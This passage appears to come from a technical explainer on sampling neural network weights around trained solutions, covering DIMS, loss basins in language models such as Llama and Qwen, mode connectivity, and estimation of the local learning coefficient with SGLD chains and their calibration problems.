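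HMC has no friction, so its particle never comes to rest, and at a positive temperature almost all of its samples have a loss above the local minimum. DIMS samples are at a local minimum, so they fit the training data as well as any nearby parameters do. The guarantee covers local minima of any loss, so a particle could in principle stop at one where the loss is high. In tests, Jacobsen and colleagues found that DIMS gave better predictions and more realistic uncertainty than earlier methods that explore the parameters around a trained network.

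DIMS does not ensure that solutions are sampled in the right proportions. In the two-weight network, a particle with enough energy to pass the saddle can stop on either branch, and its starting point, its velocity and the friction determine how often it stops on each. These frequencies need not match the posterior probability of the branches, or any uniform distribution over the solutions. Jacobsen and colleagues say that DIMS is not a traditional approximation to the posterior. It finds many different solutions, as repeated training does, but starts each search from a solution it already has.

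## Language models and sampling around one trained solution

Large language models are usually not over-parametrised while they learn from general text, although they come closer when developers later adapt them to a small dataset.

### Why pretraining ends above zero loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns from a large collection of general text. Meta reports using about 15 trillion tokens to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024 with about 8 billion weights. Zero loss requires p = 1 for every token, so each token adds one equation, giving about 1,900 equations per weight.

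Counting equations does not settle whether a language model can reach zero training loss, because the committee machine fitted more examples than it had weights. Storage capacity sets a firmer limit. A model with zero loss could reproduce its entire training text from the first token of each document. At 16 bits per weight, 8 billion weights hold 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, or less than 0.01 bits per training token, which is far too little to encode ordinary text. Pretraining also usually repeats the text only a few times or not at all, so the model has little opportunity to memorise it.

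On new text, the loss could not reach zero even with unlimited weights. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) write this loss as the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the weights, plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. If a phrase has two equally likely continuations, the best prediction gives each a probability of ½ and has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. When a model sees each text only once, its training loss is close to its loss on new text, so the entropy also limits how low the training loss can go.

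The natural replacement for the zero-loss set is the set of weights whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the trained model's loss. This set can still have many dimensions. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists changes to the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, that leave its outputs the same. Each attention head, which moves information between tokens, has a value matrix followed by an output matrix. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse doesn't change the model's outputs. Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, has 128 heads of width 256, so this symmetry alone gives 128 × 256², or 8.4 million, directions of constant loss. A language model can therefore have too few weights to fit its data and still have a large continuous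 set of equally good solutions.

### Low-loss basins and straight paths

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. It is closer to the original premise because the weights can far outnumber the examples. Urdshals and colleagues cite a study of RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, in which adjusting 200 numbers achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

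Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how far the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B can move before the models lose their abilities. They added Gaussian noise of increasing size and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant within a region around the trained weights, called a basin, and collapsed outside it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the refusal test, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Basins were wider in larger models, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights had a smooth landscape without a clear basin.

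The basins appear in the test scores rather than the training loss. A score changes only when an answer changes from right to wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues found that measures based on the probability of the text varied smoothly. They argue that the flat scores are more than a threshold effect, because answers inside the basin often changed in wording but remained correct. The loss can still rise inside such a basin, and a Gibbs distribution depends on the loss.

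The same models fail abruptly when their weights move even a short distance in the worst direction. Both results can hold because the models have so many weights. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion, so noise of 0.01 per weight moves it a total distance of about 870, but only about 0.01 along any one direction chosen in advance. A move of the same total length straight along the worst direction goes about 87,000 times as far in that direction as the noise does. Experiments with random directions can therefore miss steep increases in loss that would force a sampler to take very small steps.

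Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues found that the straight line from Qwen2.5-7B towards an officially fine-tuned version of the same model looked much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that differs more from the original data, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of training on harmful requests gave a direction along which the model quickly stopped refusing such requests but kept its other abilities.

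Straight low-loss paths are also common between networks that share part of their training. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that linear interpolation often suffices to connect copies that branch from one network, and notes that a well-known demonstration of mode connectivity on ImageNet used two copies of ResNet-50 fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists a shared early trajectory and alignment of the two networks' symmetries as the two usual conditions for such a path. This evidence isn't specific to language models, and much of it comes from image networks. Chen and colleagues made a related measurement on language models, but they recorded test scores along a line, not the loss barrier between two fine-tuned copies.

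Li and Shen tackled the harder case of language models that were pretrained separately. They first matched the two models' attention heads and hidden units, then used gradient descent to find rotations and other function-preserving changes that lowered the loss along the line between the models. Adjusting both models worked better than adjusting one. The barrier was close to zero for models with 160 million weights and small for models with billions.

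A loss barrier that is small for model merging can be enormous for a posterior sampler, because the log posterior multiplies the average loss per token by the number of tokens. Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a barrier of 0.001 per token would lower the posterior density by a factor of exp(3 × 10⁸). Alignment also reorders the hidden units in a discrete jump, so a straight line between aligned copies does not by itself give a continuous path between the original weights.

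### The local learning coefficient

Sampling the whole posterior of a language model is far from feasible, so researchers start at the trained weights w* and sample only nearby. They usually do this to estimate how much the weights can change there without raising the loss much.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure this freedom by the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

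V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c is a constant and k is a whole number, usually 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller coefficient means that the volume shrinks more slowly. With k = 1, each halving of ε halves the volume λ times over. The definition uses the loss averaged over all possible data, which the estimator approximates with the training loss.

For a model with two weights, a and b, and loss a² + b², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² instead, b has no effect. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is then a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4√ε, so λ = ½. Each curved direction adds ½ to λ, and flat directions add nothing.

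At a generic solution of an over-parametrised network, where n independent equations leave the other directions flat, the coefficient is n/2 regardless of the number of weights. It can be smaller at less regular solutions. For example, a direction in which the loss grows as a⁴ contributes ¼ instead of ½. The logarithm appears when solution surfaces cross, as in the two-weight network with target 0. That network's loss is a²b², and the low-loss area in the same square is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so λ = ½ and k = 2.

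The steepness of the walls affects the constant c but not the coefficient λ. The losses a² and 100a² both have λ = ½, although the second strip is ten times narrower.

### Estimating it with a chain

The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where L is the average training loss and γ sets the strength of a pull back to the trained weights. For n examples, they set T = (ln n)/n. The method has three steps:

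1. Start at w* and run Langevin dynamics with minibatch gradients, known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adding the pull towards w* at every step.
2. Record the loss along the chain and discard the early part, before it levels off.
3. Subtract the loss at w* from the average of the rest, and divide by T.

Thermal motion adds T/2 to the average loss for each curved direction, so dividing the excess loss by T gives a coefficient of ½ per curved direction. With 50,000 examples, T is about 0.0002, so an average excess loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92.

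With the pull, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ · h/(h + γT) to the count, which is close to the full ½ only if h is much larger than γT. If a network has curvatures of every size, there is no clear division between curved and flat directions, and the estimate depends on both the pull and the temperature.

Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and better test accuracy, even where the training loss was practically zero in every run.

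### Tests against known answers

Testing the estimator requires networks with known coefficients. The most realistic examples are deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without nonlinear units. For networks of up to 100 million weights, Lau and colleagues' estimates agreed closely with a formula by Aoyagi. However, the formula gives the smallest coefficient among all global minima, and the minimum they tested could have a larger one.

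Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. The networks had about 100,000 to 100 million weights for solutions with the smallest coefficient, but at most about 10,000 for generic solutions, where the exact calculation is much harder. They compared five minibatch samplers, with one chain per solution.

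Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a substantial share of plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. Versions that adapt the step to each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the solutions with the smallest coefficient but accurate at generic solutions, where the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high.

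No theorem explains why these chains work. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that standard convergence guarantees fail for deep linear networks because the gradient grows too fast far from the solutions. The loss w⁴ has the same problem. With step size η, a gradient step from any |w| above 1/√(2η) overshoots and lands farther from the minimum, and the next step overshoots by more. Noise eventually carries a chain that far, so a long enough run diverges, though a shorter one may measure the neighbourhood well.

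### Uses on language models

The true coefficients of language models are unknown, so researchers have to check the estimates indirectly. Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with compressibility in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. They measured how far they could compress a model, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits, before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress, and over much of training the relation between the estimate and the number of bits was close to linear. This is evidence that the estimates track a real property of the models, but it supports comparisons between models more than the absolute values.

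*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether components with higher estimates matter more to what a model does. The study used Pythia-1B on a task of closing nested brackets, and sampled the weights of one component at a time with a Metropolis accept-or-reject step. Across 144 components, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of switching each component off. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The paper also cites an application of related methods to a nine-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' outputs.

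### Step size, pull and chain length

Ji and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence against the usual SGLD estimates at this scale. They measured how far short chains of 160 updates moved the weights, for five single components and for the full model:

| Settings | Typical movement, relative to the size of the weights | Average loss of the final full model (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|
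| Very weak pull | 4.76 times | 10.56 |
| Standard pull (γ = 100), small steps | 2.96 times | 0.81 |
| Standard pull, steps ten times as large | 6.88 times | 3.42 |
| Very strong pull (γ = 10⁶) | 0.08 times | 1.41 |

The standard rows use T = 1/636. With the very weak pull, the full model did about as badly as uniform guessing among its 50,304 tokens, which has a loss of 10.83. The noise in each step was about 100,000 times as large as the loss gradient, so the chain was mostly a random walk away from the solution. With the standard pull and small steps, the chain lowered the loss by fitting the small test batch, which made the estimates negative in nearly every case. Only the very strong pull kept the predictions intact, but it overwhelmed the gradient, so the samples reflected the pull rather than the loss.

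The chains were also too short. In a larger set of runs with a very weak pull, the loss was still rising in 90.5% of cases during the part of the chain used for the estimate.

Smaller networks show the same sensitivity. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model and found that the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of the pull strength. A step that was too small could freeze the chain and give an estimate near zero. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), an estimate for one network was 116.7 ± 2.2 with settings calibrated for it, but 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from another network. Scherlis and Belrose object to the "ad-hoc localizing term" and to the many passes through the data that the chains need.

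Another problem arises when w* is not a minimum, as is usual partway through training. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that a constant slope g with no curvature gives an estimate of −|g|²/(γT²). With γ = 100, T = 1/636 and a slope of 0.1, this is about −40, although a volume exponent cannot be negative. Cai proposes using the variance of the loss along the chain, which does not require the loss at the minimum. But a slope also affects the variance, and random differences between minibatches can dominate it. Cai subtracts the contribution from these differences, which was 77.5% of the raw value in one test on small networks.

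Defenders of the method answer some of these doubts by calibrating the sampler. Lau and colleagues recommend a step size at which a Metropolis test would accept 90% to 95% of moves, a fairly weak pull toward the trained solution, and a chain long enough for the loss to level off. They acknowledge that a stronger pull or a shorter chain can prevent negative estimates but may also hide the local geometry. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) calibrated its sampler carefully, comparing many settings before running eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarding the first 2,500 steps of each.

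In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) decompose the patterns in text into components of different strength and prove, under some assumptions, that the learning coefficient estimate hardly depends on the weakest ones. The estimate may therefore describe the geometry for a simplified version of the data, for which the trained weights are closer to a minimum. On this view, lower temperatures reveal finer patterns. This could explain why estimates are stable when w* is not an exact minimum, but it does not justify estimates from a chain that has left the solution's neighbourhood.

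Ji and colleagues responded by restricting the perturbations to a region where predictions barely change. There the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so the estimate added little to what the curvatures showed. The curvatures had no gap between large and small values. In the quadratic approximation, the estimate grew about fourfold with each tenfold drop in temperature over the lowest temperatures they examined, so it did not converge to a single coefficient.

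Even sampling around one trained solution becomes difficult at low temperature. Ji and colleagues ran Metropolis-corrected chains on seven components at six stages of training, over a range of temperatures and pull strengths. For 405 of the 630 combinations, the chains met the convergence criteria for both the true loss and its quadratic approximation. Many failures occurred at the lowest temperatures, where the steepest directions forced small steps and movement in other directions was slow. Each chain sampled the weights of one component of one trained model, with all other weights fixed.

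### What a local sample cannot reveal

A chain that is pulled back towards w* can't show how much probability lies elsewhere, even if it mixes perfectly. In the leaky two-weight network from the previous section, the local learning coefficient is ½ at every solution on both branches. A local chain on one branch would give the correct coefficient but wouldn't show that the other branch exists.

The coefficient can help compare regions that researchers already know. For a large number of examples n, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability near w* is approximately

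nL(w*) + λ ln n

plus smaller terms, up to a constant shared by all regions. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient eventually dominates as n grows. But a difference in average loss counts n times, so for a language model even a tiny one can outweigh a large difference in λ. When both the loss and the coefficient are equal, as on the two leaky branches, the smaller terms decide the proportions, and the estimator does not measure them.

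Local samples can still be useful for following one model through training or comparing its components, but posterior predictions made from them include only the uncertainty around one solution. Starting a local chain from each of several trained models would cover more regions but, as with Bayesian deep ensembles, might not sample them in proportion to their posterior probability.
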